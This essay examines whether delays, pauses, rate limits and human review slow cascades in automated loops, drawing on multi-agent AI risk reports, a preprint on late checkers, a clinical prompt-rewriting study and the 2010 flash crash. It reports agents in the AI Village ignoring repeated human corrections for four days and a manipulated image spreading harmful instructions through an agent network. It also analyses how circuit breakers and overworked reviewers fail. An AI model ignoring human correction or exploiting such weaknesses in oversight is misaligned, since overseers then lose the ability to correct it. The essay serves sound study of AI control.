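# Whether delay or human review slows harmful cascades in automated feedback loops

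## Feedback loops and the ways of slowing them

A feedback loop is a system whose output becomes part of its own later input. Automated systems often form such loops. Trading programs react to prices that other trading programs have just moved, and servers resend requests that failed because too many servers were resending requests. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan, act through software tools and check the result before acting again, read files that other agents wrote. Most of these loops are harmless, but some turn a small fault into a crash or an outage faster than the people in charge can follow. People therefore often propose slowing the system with a waiting time, a pause or required human approval. Whether this helps depends on what the delay changes in the loop, and these measures change quite different things.

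Out-of-office replies can form a feedback loop when two people go on holiday with automatic replies switched on and one has just written to the other. Each reply causes exactly one more, so the traffic neither grows nor stops. The loop's gain is the number of further actions that one action causes in one pass round the loop, and here it is one. If three absent people are on a mailing list that sends every reply to everyone, each reply sets off one from each of the other two. The gain is then two, and after ten passes a single reply has led to a round of about a thousand. With a gain below one, each round is smaller than the last and the exchange eventually stops. If the replies fill the mail server's disk, and the invoicing program that sends through the same server stops too, the fault has become a cascade, which means it has spread from one part of a system to others, with each failure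 causing further ones.

The same arithmetic holds for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed rose only with the logarithm of the network's size, as expected when the gain is above one. At a gain of 1.5, for example, one becomes about a million in 34 passes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, gives a comparable threshold for contagion through the network of dependencies between agents. It models the timing of faults as a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely.

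### Five things called slowing down

An action delay adds time before the automated system's own next action takes effect, for example by holding each automatic reply in the outbox for an hour. A rate limit caps how many actions the system may take in a given time. Many mail programs, for example, automatically reply to the same sender only once in several days. A pause is a complete stop for a set time, usually because some measure has crossed a threshold. In markets, people call it a halt or a circuit breaker. A review gate holds an action until a person or an automated checker has approved it. How much a gate can do depends on review capacity, the number of items reviewers can check properly in a given time.

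The fifth measure, correction delay, is the time between a fault and the moment its correction takes effect. Hardly anyone proposes lengthening it on purpose, but the other measures lengthen it as a side effect. A rule that every change must wait three days, for example, delays corrections as well as harmful changes. A late correction can also overshoot its target because it is based on outdated information.

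### A worked example

If each faulty action in a system causes 1.5 more per cycle, and a cycle lasts one hour, a single fault leads to 1.5 faulty actions after one hour, 2.25 after two, and about 130 in the twelfth generation, after 12 hours. If an action delay stretches the cycle to two hours, the loop completes only six cycles in 12 hours, and the newest generation has about 11 faulty actions. It reaches about 130 after 24 hours. With gain *g* and cycle length *T*, the newest generation after *t* hours has *g* to the power *t/T* members. The delay changes only *T*, so it postpones the growth but does not end it.

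A reviewer who removes half of the faulty actions before they can cause anything lowers the gain *g* from 1.5 to 0.75. One fault then leads to about four faulty actions in total, including the first, because 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. This total is the same whether a cycle takes an hour or a millisecond. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of the faulty actions lowers the gain to 1.5 × (1 − *c*), which is below one when *c* is more than a third. At 30 per cent, the gain is 1.05 and the loop still grows, though slowly.

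| Measure | Newest generation after 12 hours | All faulty actions by then |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-hour cycle) | 130 | 387 |
| Action delay (two-hour cycle) | 11 | 32 |
| Rate limit of ten faulty actions an hour | 10 | 91 |
| Four-hour pause after the sixth generation | 26 | 75 |
| Review gate that removes half | 0.03 | 4 |

The rate limit turns runaway growth into a steady ten an hour for as long as the system runs, provided it discards the surplus. If the system queues the surplus instead, it only postpones the problem. If nobody changes anything during the four-hour pause, the loop still reaches 130, but at hour 16 instead of hour 12.

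These figures are averages, so individual cases can differ. If the number of further faults each fault causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, about four in ten chains that start from a single fault die out without intervention. A loop that stopped after somebody slowed it may therefore have been about to stop anyway.

Some feedback loops do damage that does not depend on their speed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, working each time from its own previous version. After every round, the model was tested on ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Waiting a week between rewrites would not have reduced the loss.

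### Three ways in which waiting can help

Waiting can help, but only if something else happens in the meantime.

If an operator stops the loop at hour six, the one-hour loop has produced 32 faulty actions in total and the two-hour loop only eight. This comparison assumes that the operator steps in at the same hour in both cases. Operators mostly learn of a fault from its effects, and the delay postpones those too. An alarm that goes off when the newest generation reaches 11 faulty actions does so at hour six in the fast loop and at hour 12 in the slow one, after the same amount of damage. The delay therefore reduces damage only between the alarm and the stop. If the operator takes four hours to stop the loop after the alarm, the newest generation grows to 58 faulty actions in the fast loop and 26 in the slow one.

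A loop's gain can fall for a reason outside the loop when missing information or resources arrive. For example, an overloaded server clears its backlog, a shop corrects a wrong price, or a developer publishes a fix for a broken program. A timed pause relies on the missing information or resources arriving before the timer runs out.

A check may also filter out bad items, as a reviewer does. The delay is then only a side effect, and the benefit depends on the share of bad items caught. Two checkers that each catch half of the bad items would together reduce the gain from 1.5 to 0.375 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.75 if they missed the same items. Language models used as checkers tend towards the second case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models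 that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

The same framework, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, also describes an error that time alone did not correct. In mid-2025, four AI agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event. One of them referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another created an empty file named as if it held the list, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. These messages were only advice, and no action required anyone's approval. Each agent spent more than eight hours of working time on the search before a person stepped in and ended it.

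### Proposals for groups of AI agents

Several groups have extended these measures to AI agents that interact with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulation could require systems to pause their interactions, or return to earlier strategies, when behaviour crosses set thresholds. Its precedent for pauses is the brief halt in the flash crash of 2010. For the most important systems, it also suggests limiting the size and frequency of learning updates, and limiting the number of agents that may interact, perhaps through something like a congestion charge. Limiting the number of agents is more interesting than pausing them, because having fewer agents within reach of each action can lower the gain, while a pause only delays a cascade. These are suggestions rather than findings, since research on such dynamics has, as the paper acknowledges, mostly studied small,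 abstract games with simple AI systems.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a graded response. Monitors would watch for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The first response would be local, with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular fast-moving agents, and the last would be a pause of all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This restart rule matters more than the pause itself, because a timer could end the pause before anyone had understood the problem.

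Reid and colleagues say they make no policy recommendations, but their list of controls is the most detailed of the three. Their example is a market in which consumers' shopping agents all watch the same prices. One seller cuts its price slightly and a crowd of agents switches to it; the seller then raises its price, and the crowd moves on to the next. The controls they list for this are mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give providers, regulators and other agents time to respond, and circuit breakers that trigger pauses or rate limits. They expect the delays to both slow and damp the loop. Delays do slow the loop, but they don't necessarily damp it, because an agent that acts after a delay acts on an older price, and late reactions can make the swings larger.

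For transactions between organisations, they also propose human approval of high-value commitments, which they acknowledge would slow transactions, and a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. They want hard limits on the rate at which each agent can act, but acknowledge that the thresholds are difficult to set.

Governments ask for related measures in more general terms. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations. Under Singapore's governance framework for agents, organisations should define checkpoints at which a person must approve sensitive actions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for instance with a stop button. None of these texts specifies how long a system should wait or what it should wait for.

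### How pauses and reviewers fail

The opposing worry is that every such measure adds another possible point of failure, and reviewers are the obvious weak point. Reid and colleagues describe how a person who faces a stream of approval requests starts to trust the automated output and approves by reflex, and in time loses the skill to judge it. In the worked example, this failure occurs when the volume of actions passes a definite threshold. Suppose the reviewer can properly check 20 actions an hour and catches half of the faulty ones among them. With up to 30 actions an hour, the reviewer checks at least two-thirds of them and the gain stays at or below one. At 100 an hour, 80 pass unchecked, so the reviewer removes only a tenth of the faults and the gain is back at 1.35.

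One proposed remedy is a fixed limit on each reviewer's load. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The same proposal includes planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, propose sending a person only the outputs the model is uncertain about. This saves capacity but lets through confident mistakes, which most need a second look. Xing and Lin note that such checks also use computing power and energy, and they suggest fewer of them where little is at stake.

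Human reviewers can fail even when they have time to intervene. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts that the operators had a minute to override the system but decided to trust it.

The problem with pauses is that they tend to come late. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tested a circuit breaker that halts a whole fleet of AI agents once the observed loss reaches a tolerated amount. With instant observation, the final loss was 1.03 times that amount, but with observations fifty time steps old it was 2.2 times, because the breaker reacts to losses that are already irreversible. Separate limits on each agent were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand they allowed 48 times the tolerated loss, even though every agent stayed within its own limit.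 The paper promotes a rival control, a common budget from which agents must reserve before they act, so its tests may favor that design. However, the effect of the lag does not depend on the rival control, and the same gap between alarm and stop makes the cascade in the worked example grow.

Someone also has to be able to call the pause. Reid and colleagues observe that when a fault spreads through services that many organisations share, no operator can halt it alone, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption.

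## Late corrections in groups of language models

When several language models work on a question together, one can make a mistake that the others then treat as evidence. Designers therefore often add a checker, usually another language model, to flag false claims. The agents keep working during the check, so each objection concerns a claim they made several rounds earlier. Because of this delay, an error can grow even at a gain of exactly one, where it would stay the same size if left uncorrected.

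A preprint posted in June 2026 and revised in September works out when this happens. It contains a mathematical model with an exact limit on how strongly a late checker may correct, and several experiments with language models. The limit follows from the model's assumptions, but it is much less clear whether real checkers meet them. The revision withdraws or weakens several earlier claims.

### The model and its limit

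Suppose that a few agents are estimating the length of a bridge. It is 300 metres long and they all say 400. In its simplest form, the model describes the group's error with one equation:

e(t+1) = e(t) − βe(t−δ)

Here e(t) is the group's estimate minus the true value in round t. The first term on the right, e(t), means that an error persists unless corrected. The delay δ is how many rounds late the check is, so e(t−δ) is the error the checker saw. The strength β is the share of that old error the agents now subtract. If β is 0.5 and the checker saw an error of 100 metres, the agents subtract 50 metres.

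Without a delay, the equation becomes e(t+1) = (1 − β)e(t), and the error shrinks if β is between zero and two. If β is between one and two, the estimate overshoots the true value every round, but by less each time. With a delay of δ rounds, where δ is at least one, the error approaches zero only if β is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4δ+2)).

The formula comes from the borderline case, in which the error swings forever at a constant height, as in e(t) = cos(θt). This wave changes by −2 sin(θ/2) sin(θ(t + ½)) from one round to the next, and under the equation that change must equal −β cos(θ(t − δ)). The two sides have the same height if β = 2 sin(θ/2) and peak at the same moment if θ = π/(2δ + 1). Substituting this θ into the expression for β gives the limit. Faster waves also satisfy the equation, but only at larger values of β. A full borderline swing lasts 4δ + 2 rounds, which is 22 rounds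 for a checker that is five rounds late.

| Delay δ in rounds | Error dies out if β is below | No overshoot if β is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The last column gives the greatest strength at which a constant error shrinks towards zero without ever passing it. For delays of one round or more, this strength equals δ^δ/(δ+1)^(δ+1), which also follows from the equation. At strengths between the values in the two columns, the estimate overshoots but eventually settles.

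The full model adds a network in which the agents also influence one another and some may be fixed to the truth. Conversation with these fixed agents removes part of an error before the checker acts. If half of an error survives each round of conversation, the limit for a delay of two rounds rises from 0.62 to 0.78. The simple equation describes the worst case, in which conversation removes none of the error.

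Messages between agents can be late too. If they are as late as the checks, the limit applies to the neighbours' pull and the checker's pull added together, so a checker whose pull is within the limit on its own may still make the group unstable. According to the preprint's abstract, equal delays are the most unstable case, but the revised text includes a counterexample. For one pair of strengths for the two pulls, the group is stable when messages and checks are both one round late, but unstable when messages are immediate and checks are two rounds late, even though the total delay is the same.

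### Half a correction, five rounds late

In the bridge example, a reasonable correction becomes harmful. Suppose the agents have said 400 metres for at least six rounds, so their error has been constant. We set this error to 1, and the checker removes half of any error it sees.

With immediate checks, the error falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the estimate soon settles at 300 metres.

When checks arrive five rounds late, the first two rounds look even better, with the error falling to 0.5 and then to zero. But the checks that arrive in the next four rounds still concern the old estimate of 400 metres, so the agents subtract another 0.5 each time. The error is −0.5 in round three, −1 in round four, −1.5 in round five and −2 in round six. The agents have now made six corrections of 0.5 when two would have been enough. In round seven they act on the error of 0.5 from round one and subtract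 another 0.25, which brings the error to −2.25 and their estimate of the bridge's length to 75 metres.

The same thing then happens in the other direction, starting from a larger error. The error climbs to 4.63 in round 17 and falls to −9.47 in round 27, so each swing is about twice as large as the one before.

| Round | No delay, β = 0.5 | Five rounds late, β = 0.5 | Five rounds late, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
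| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.01 | −2.25 | −0.36 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.56 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 4.63 | −0.04 |
| 27 | 0.00 | −9.47 | 0.19 |

An error of −9.47 corresponds to a bridge measuring −647 metres. A linear equation allows this impossible value, but real agents would presumably stop well before reaching it. The model is therefore useful for predicting whether swings start, but not how large they become.

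### Slower checkers, gentler corrections

A slower checker must therefore make weaker corrections. For long delays, the limit on correction strength is close to π/(2δ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. The last column of the table uses a strength of 0.2, which is below the checker's limit of 0.28. The estimate still overshoots, to −0.60 at worst, but the next swing reaches only 0.34 and later swings keep shrinking.

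When corrections arrive five rounds late, the agents can subtract at most about a fifteenth of the old error each round without any overshoot. At that rate, the error takes eight rounds to halve, whereas an immediate check with a strength of 0.5 halves it in one round.

The strengths of late checkers also add up. A checker that is five rounds late and has a strength of 0.2 is safe alone, but two of them together remove 0.4 of the old error, which is above the limit. A team that responds to bad output by adding another slow checker could therefore make a stable group unstable, even though people usually expect a second reviewer only to catch more errors.

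The model measures delay in rounds rather than minutes, so a correction arrives fewer rounds late if the agents act more slowly. Suppose a check takes 50 minutes and the agents complete a round every ten minutes, so that δ is five. If the agents wait 50 minutes between rounds instead, δ falls to one and the limit on correction strength rises from 0.28 to 1.00. At a strength of 0.5, the error then overshoots to −0.25 and has nearly vanished after five hours, whereas with ten-minute rounds it reaches −9.47 after four and a half hours. An action delay only postponed the growth in the uncorrected loop, but here it can stabilise the group by giving the checker time to catch up. It stops helping if it also delays the checker, for instance because agents and checker send their messages through the same queue.

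A simulation tested the limit on a random network of ten agents, two of which always held the truth. The checker's correction levelled off for large errors, which made the system nonlinear and a little more realistic. Swings began within two per cent of the predicted strength at delays of one, two and three rounds. This supports the mathematics, but the simulated agents were equations, and language models might react to a checker differently.

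### Agents that followed a late suggestion

To see how language models behave in such a loop, the author gave groups of agents eight questions with numerical answers. In every round, a program outside the models calculated a suggestion for each agent. As in the equation, it took the agent's current estimate and subtracted half of the error from an earlier round. The agent received this number and the other agents' estimates, with instructions to follow the suggestion and its peers and to use no outside knowledge.

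The author ran this experiment on six open models, with three runs per question, and compared suggestions based on the current error with suggestions based on the error five rounds earlier. A run overshot if the group's average estimate was clearly above the truth at one point and clearly below it at another. With the five-round lag, 96 to 100 per cent of runs overshot in five of the models and 58 per cent in the sixth, Mistral-Nemo-12B. Without the lag, one model overshot in 4 per cent of runs and the others never did. For Qwen3.6-35B, the lag raised the standard deviation of the group's error over the later rounds, scaled to the size of each question's answer, from 0.055 to 0.265. The standard deviation rose on all eight questions, which would happen by chance once in 256 times.

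The difference is large and consistent, but the set-up nearly guarantees it. At a strength of 0.5, the equation predicts stability without a lag and instability with a lag of five. The program computed every correction from that equation, so the models mostly had to copy a number. The experiment shows that they did copy it, and that they did not detect or smooth out a suggestion that was leading them away from the answer. Mistral-Nemo's lower figure shows that some models depart from the suggestion more than others.

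The runs were also too short to show long-term behavior. A borderline swing at a lag of five takes 22 rounds, and each run had 22 recorded states, enough for about one swing. The paper therefore does not claim that the swings persist.

Several of the preprint's corrections concern this experiment. The saved files labelled the two lags one and six, but the code had applied lags of zero and five. This error led to the earlier claim that only weak correction with a short delay was stable, when correction at a strength of 1.5 with no lag is also stable. The planned analysis would have kept only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount. That rule left two of the six models with no zero-lag runs, so the comparison across all runs is exploratory. The program that read the models' answers took the last thing that looked like a number, and because the full answers were not saved,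 nobody can check how often it misread them. The records are also inconsistent about whether each group contained one deliberately faulty agent or three.

### Factual questions

Checkers of language models are more often meant to catch false statements than to adjust numbers. The preprint's early experiments on catching false statements used small sets of questions, picked because models found them hard. The results were inconclusive about delay but suggestive about the strength of correction. On 20 questions from PsiloQA, a collection for studying false statements by language models, final error was low by an automated score in 16 cases when the checker's instructions were strong, and in eight when they were more forceful still. Delay made no difference to either figure. On a similar set from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the more forceful checker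 also did slightly worse, with two or three successes against four. These are few questions, and making a prompt more forceful changes more than the strength of correction, unlike raising a number in an equation, but the direction of the results is consistent with the design rule.

In September 2026 the author ran a much larger test, with 200 new questions from each of the two collections. Three agents answered freely and four always repeated wrong answers. A checker, another copy of the same model, read a short piece of evidence and commented either on the agents' latest answers or on those from five rounds earlier. Each question went through 48 recorded states under each condition. The test took 226,800 requests to the model.

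Even so, the study could not show whether late checks made the answers swing more or less. It was meant to measure how much the share of wrong answers varied over the last 24 states, which required every answer to be either right or wrong. But the agents declined to answer in about 27 per cent of the later positions on PsiloQA and 12 per cent on TruthfulQA, so the author calculated the result for every way of filling those gaps. The possible effect of the delay ranged from −0.21 to +0.21 on PsiloQA and from −0.14 to +0.13 on TruthfulQA, on a measure that cannot exceed 0.5.

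Simple counts of the answers are more informative, although the author chose them only after seeing earlier results. With late checks, the share of correct answers rose from 59.8 to 61.2 per cent on PsiloQA and from 78.1 to 79.1 per cent on TruthfulQA, but both changes could be due to chance. The share of clearly wrong answers and its variation from round to round barely changed. Only the share of abstentions on TruthfulQA changed by more than chance would explain, falling from 12.8 to 11.6 per cent. The author rightly says that this does not prove that late checks have no effect. But if late checks had made the agents swing between right and wrong answers as violently as the numerical estimates swung, these counts would probably show some sign of it.

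The test also had no condition without a checker, so it cannot show whether checking helped. It used only one model and two delays. On TruthfulQA, the checker's evidence contained the reference answer, which most checkers don't have. A language model that had already seen the overall results labelled thousands of unclear answers, with no independent human judgement.

There is also a good reason why the numerical result need not carry over to factual errors. In the numerical task, a correction tells agents which way to move and by how much, so it goes out of date as their estimates change. "Take off 50 metres" is good advice to agents who say 400 but bad advice to agents who have already reached 300. A factual correction usually contains the answer itself, so it stays correct even if it arrives late. If a checker responds to a claim from five rounds ago by saying that the capital of Australia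 is Canberra, agents who still say Sydney can change their answer, and agents who already say Canberra have no reason to change theirs, so they can't overshoot.

The preprint's abstract goes further and claims that factual answering eliminates the instability. The revised text shows why this is too strong. For example, an error might grow by one unit every round because the faulty agents keep talking, while the checker removes the amount it saw one round earlier, up to two units, and the error can never fall below zero. Starting from zero, the error goes 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and then repeats. In this example, a steady supply of new mistakes is enough to keep the error swinging, even though it never overshoots the truth. The error dies out when the supply stops.

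Earlier correction may help in factual debates by giving false claims less time to spread. *Interruptible Multi Agent Debate* let agents interrupt one another mid-speech. In groups that began with one wrong agent and two right ones, this method scored 79.2 per cent, against 68.7 and 73.8 per cent for two comparison methods. The interruptions improved listeners' answers more often than they worsened them. Interrupting changes who speaks as well as when, so the gain may not come from speed alone.

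### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

Swings can also arise when a system corrects itself immediately, if each correction is too strong for the evidence behind it. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied such a system, Pythia, in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Pythia uses one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, both to decide whether a doctor's note mentions a symptom and to improve the instructions for that decision. The next round starts from the rewritten instructions.

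Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for three symptoms. The researchers used 200 for development, so that Pythia could learn from its errors on them, and kept the other 200 for validation. Shortness of breath appeared in 23 per cent of the notes, chest pain in 12 per cent and brain fog, a loss of concentration and memory after Covid, in 3 per cent. Each prompt began as only the name of the symptom.

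In every round, Pythia classified the development notes and measured its sensitivity (the share of notes with the symptom that it found) and its specificity (the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly classified as not having it). If one of them was below its target, the model explained each relevant error and then wrote a new prompt meant to avoid these errors. If both were too low, it worked on sensitivity first. When a new prompt scored worse than the previous one, Pythia went back to the previous one and used the failed prompt as an example of what to avoid. The researchers ran it for seven rounds per symptom.

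The safeguard did not prevent large swings. For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes moved between one and zero, and in rounds three and six the system found no cases. Its accuracy in those rounds was still 95 to 97 per cent, because most patients did not have brain fog and the system classified them correctly. According to the paper, the system tightened its criteria, missed cases, and then loosened the criteria too far.

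Cagan and colleagues then compared two interventions. A guiding agent monitored the scores, paused the process whenever they failed to improve, and told the system to try another direction. A selector agent acted only after all seven rounds, picking the prompt with the best score on the development notes. The table shows F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of reported cases that are real, and runs from zero to one.

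| Symptom | Round 1 | Round 7 | Guiding agent | Selector agent | Best of the seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The selector did at least as well as the guiding agent on all three symptoms, but it picked the prompt from round one each time, discarding everything Pythia did in the six later rounds. Stopping after the first round would have given the same scores with one round instead of seven. For brain fog, the selector also missed the much better prompt from round two. The table therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the researchers' claim that choosing afterwards is safer than intervening along the way.

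The guiding agent failed mostly on brain fog, where it scored 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the validation notes because it had fitted the prompt to peculiarities of the notes it could see. On shortness of breath, it matched the selector. Massachusetts General Hospital's summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), states that guidance intensified the swings, but the paper reports that the swings on the development notes became smaller while the gap between development and validation grew.

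The brain fog results are also the weakest, because only six of the 200 notes (3 per cent) were positive. A system that finds one of the six and raises one false alarm has an F1 score of 0.25, while finding two with one false alarm gives 0.44. The difference between the selected prompt and the best one could therefore be a single patient. The same caution applies to the paper's headline figure, a 331 per cent improvement over a word list that experts compiled. That list flagged every note for brain fog and scored 0.058. On shortness of breath, the experts' list scored higher than Pythia, with 0.79 against 0.75.

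According to the paper, instability was worse for rarer symptoms. The collapse on brain fog fits that pattern, but the final scores do not, since the score for shortness of breath fell by 45 per cent and the score for chest pain, which is rarer, fell by 17 per cent. All the notes came from one institution. The paper reports only one run of seven rounds per symptom, so the variation between runs is unknown.

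The study did not vary the delay. Each rewrite responded to the errors of a recent prompt, and the trouble came from drawing large conclusions from a few cases. In the delayed-correction model, this resembles a strength that is too high, although a prompt has no single number to turn down. Waiting between rounds would have changed nothing, because no new notes would have arrived. More labelled cases of brain fog would probably have helped more than either intervention.

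Waiting until all seven rounds had finished to choose a prompt was also safe only because no patient's care depended on the prompts while Pythia was testing them. The final choice served as a review before any prompt was used outside the loop. A system that rewrites its instructions while in use has no such review, so any harm from the worst version has already happened by the time somebody picks the best one.

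The selector still relied on the same development score as Pythia's built-in safeguard, so it could not detect a fault in the score itself. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes a prompt-rewriting loop that accepts an edit only if it improves the combined score and passes four validity tests. Between sessions, an expert reads the prompt and a sample of its results. The expert found that earlier prompts had inflated the scores by telling the model which answer was the usual one and roughly how often each answer should occur. Removing these hints lowered the score by about 0.04, so a selector using only the score would have kept them. The expert was slower than the loop, but the loop paused during the review, so the corrections applied to the current prompt rather than one from several rounds earlier.

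## The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than five per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what is now called the flash crash. The recovery began after trading in a single futures contract in Chicago paused automatically for five seconds, far too short a time for human review. Many people credit the pause with ending the crash. In New York, a stock exchange and many trading firms also slowed down or stopped that afternoon, and some shares there briefly traded at one cent.

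The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. Their staff published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash and a final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), at the end of September.

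### A program that sold more when others traded more

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract was worth about $55,000 on the day of the crash. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, so that if prices fall, the profit on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

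Markets had already fallen that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the company as Waddell & Reed. It used a program that aimed to sell nine per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the final report, the company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when it used people as well as programs that considered price and time.

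Traders often hide a large order by selling a fixed share of the volume. This works well when high volume means that many investors want to trade, but volume also includes resales. If one trading firm buys a contract and sells it to another a second later, the volume rises even though no investor has taken the contract off the market.

This makes the selling program part of a feedback loop. Suppose other people trade 30,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 2,700. If each contract it sells leads to five contracts of trading, counting the sale itself, the next minute's target rises by 0.45 contracts for each one sold. The gain is then 0.45, and the program's sales level off at about 4,900 a minute, nearly double the original 2,700. For the rule alone to make sales keep growing, the gain would have to exceed one, which means each contract would have to change hands more than 11 times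 within a minute.

The resales came largely from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less and rarely hold much for long. They bought many of the fund company's contracts at first but could not keep them all. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini account and found that the fast firms and slower intermediaries together never held a net total of more than 6,000 contracts. According to the final report, the fast firms then passed contracts back and forth. In the last 14 seconds or so before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200.

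Kirilenko and colleagues found the same relationship between price changes and the fast firms' buying and selling on 6 May as on the three previous days. The slower intermediaries, however, changed their behaviour. A rule that stops fast programs only when they behave unusually might therefore have stopped little.

Other investors bought too few contracts to absorb the selling. The trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* that investors who wanted to keep a position sold a net 80,000 or so contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while others bought about 50,000. The program had sold about 35,000 by then, slightly more than the difference. Arbitrageurs, who profit when two versions of the same thing have different prices, bought some of the surplus E-minis cheaply and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like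 a share. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to blaming the fund company. It calculated that the company accounted for less than five per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. Other sellers therefore made nearly all the sales in that period, even if many of them were reselling. But the nine per cent rule could still be at fault, because a program that bases its sales on the previous minute's volume makes a smaller share of sales when volume jumps. If volume rises by 80 per cent in a minute, nine per cent of the old volume is only five per cent of the new.

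The E-mini lost about five per cent between 2:41 and 2:45:28. By then, traders' standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than one per cent of the number at the start of the day. The program alone, at its average pace so far, would have used up those offers in about 23 seconds.

### What traders did during the pause

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini. It protects against chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, usually to limit a loss. When few people are buying, one of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

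Stop Logic pauses the market if the latest trade would set off a series of stop-loss orders that push the price outside a permitted range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, or roughly half a per cent. The trigger depends on what would happen next, whereas the circuit breaker for AI agents in *The Irreversibility Budget* reacted to losses that had already occurred. The E-mini could therefore fall by about ten times the permitted range without triggering a pause, because it fell in many small steps.

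During the five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day, to set a single reopening price. Normal trading resumed at 2:45:33. According to FOW's summary of the official findings, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. Prices steadied, and then the E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY. The E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55 according to Aldrich and colleagues, but only close to it by 3:08 according to the official report.

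The fund company's program kept running after the pause and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by 2:51, two to three times as fast as before, yet the price rose. The pause therefore cannot have worked by stopping the original seller. Something must have brought buyers back or made other sellers hold off.

The pause may have helped because it added an auction as well as time. In continuous trading, each new sell order takes the best remaining offer to buy, however low it is. An auction collects orders from both sides first and matches them at one price, so a seller who arrives a moment before the buyers doesn't have to accept a very low price. The pause also kept the fast firms from passing contracts around for those five seconds. Nobody can tell from this one event whether the waiting or the auction mattered more. A speed bump, which delays every order by the same short time, does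 not by itself include an auction.

In five seconds, a program can recalculate its prices thousands of times, while a person who has just noticed a crash barely has time to read the screen. If the buyers who returned did so during the pause, most of them were probably programs or people already watching closely.

### Why shares kept falling

Some shares had their worst falls while the E-mini was recovering, and Accenture's was the most extreme. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011), in an account written with the exchange's help, gives Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture as examples of shares that kept falling after futures had turned.

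| New York time | E-mini futures | Accenture shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2:45:28 | Low of the day, trading pauses | |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | |
| 2:46 | Recovering | $39.98 |
| 2:49 | Recovering | $0.01 |
| 2:50 | Recovering | $39.51 |
| 2:55 | Back at the pre-crash level | |

Accenture's share price fell almost to zero and recovered within four minutes, although the company's underlying value had not changed that much. The price fell so far because, for a moment, hardly anyone was offering to buy the shares at a reasonable price.

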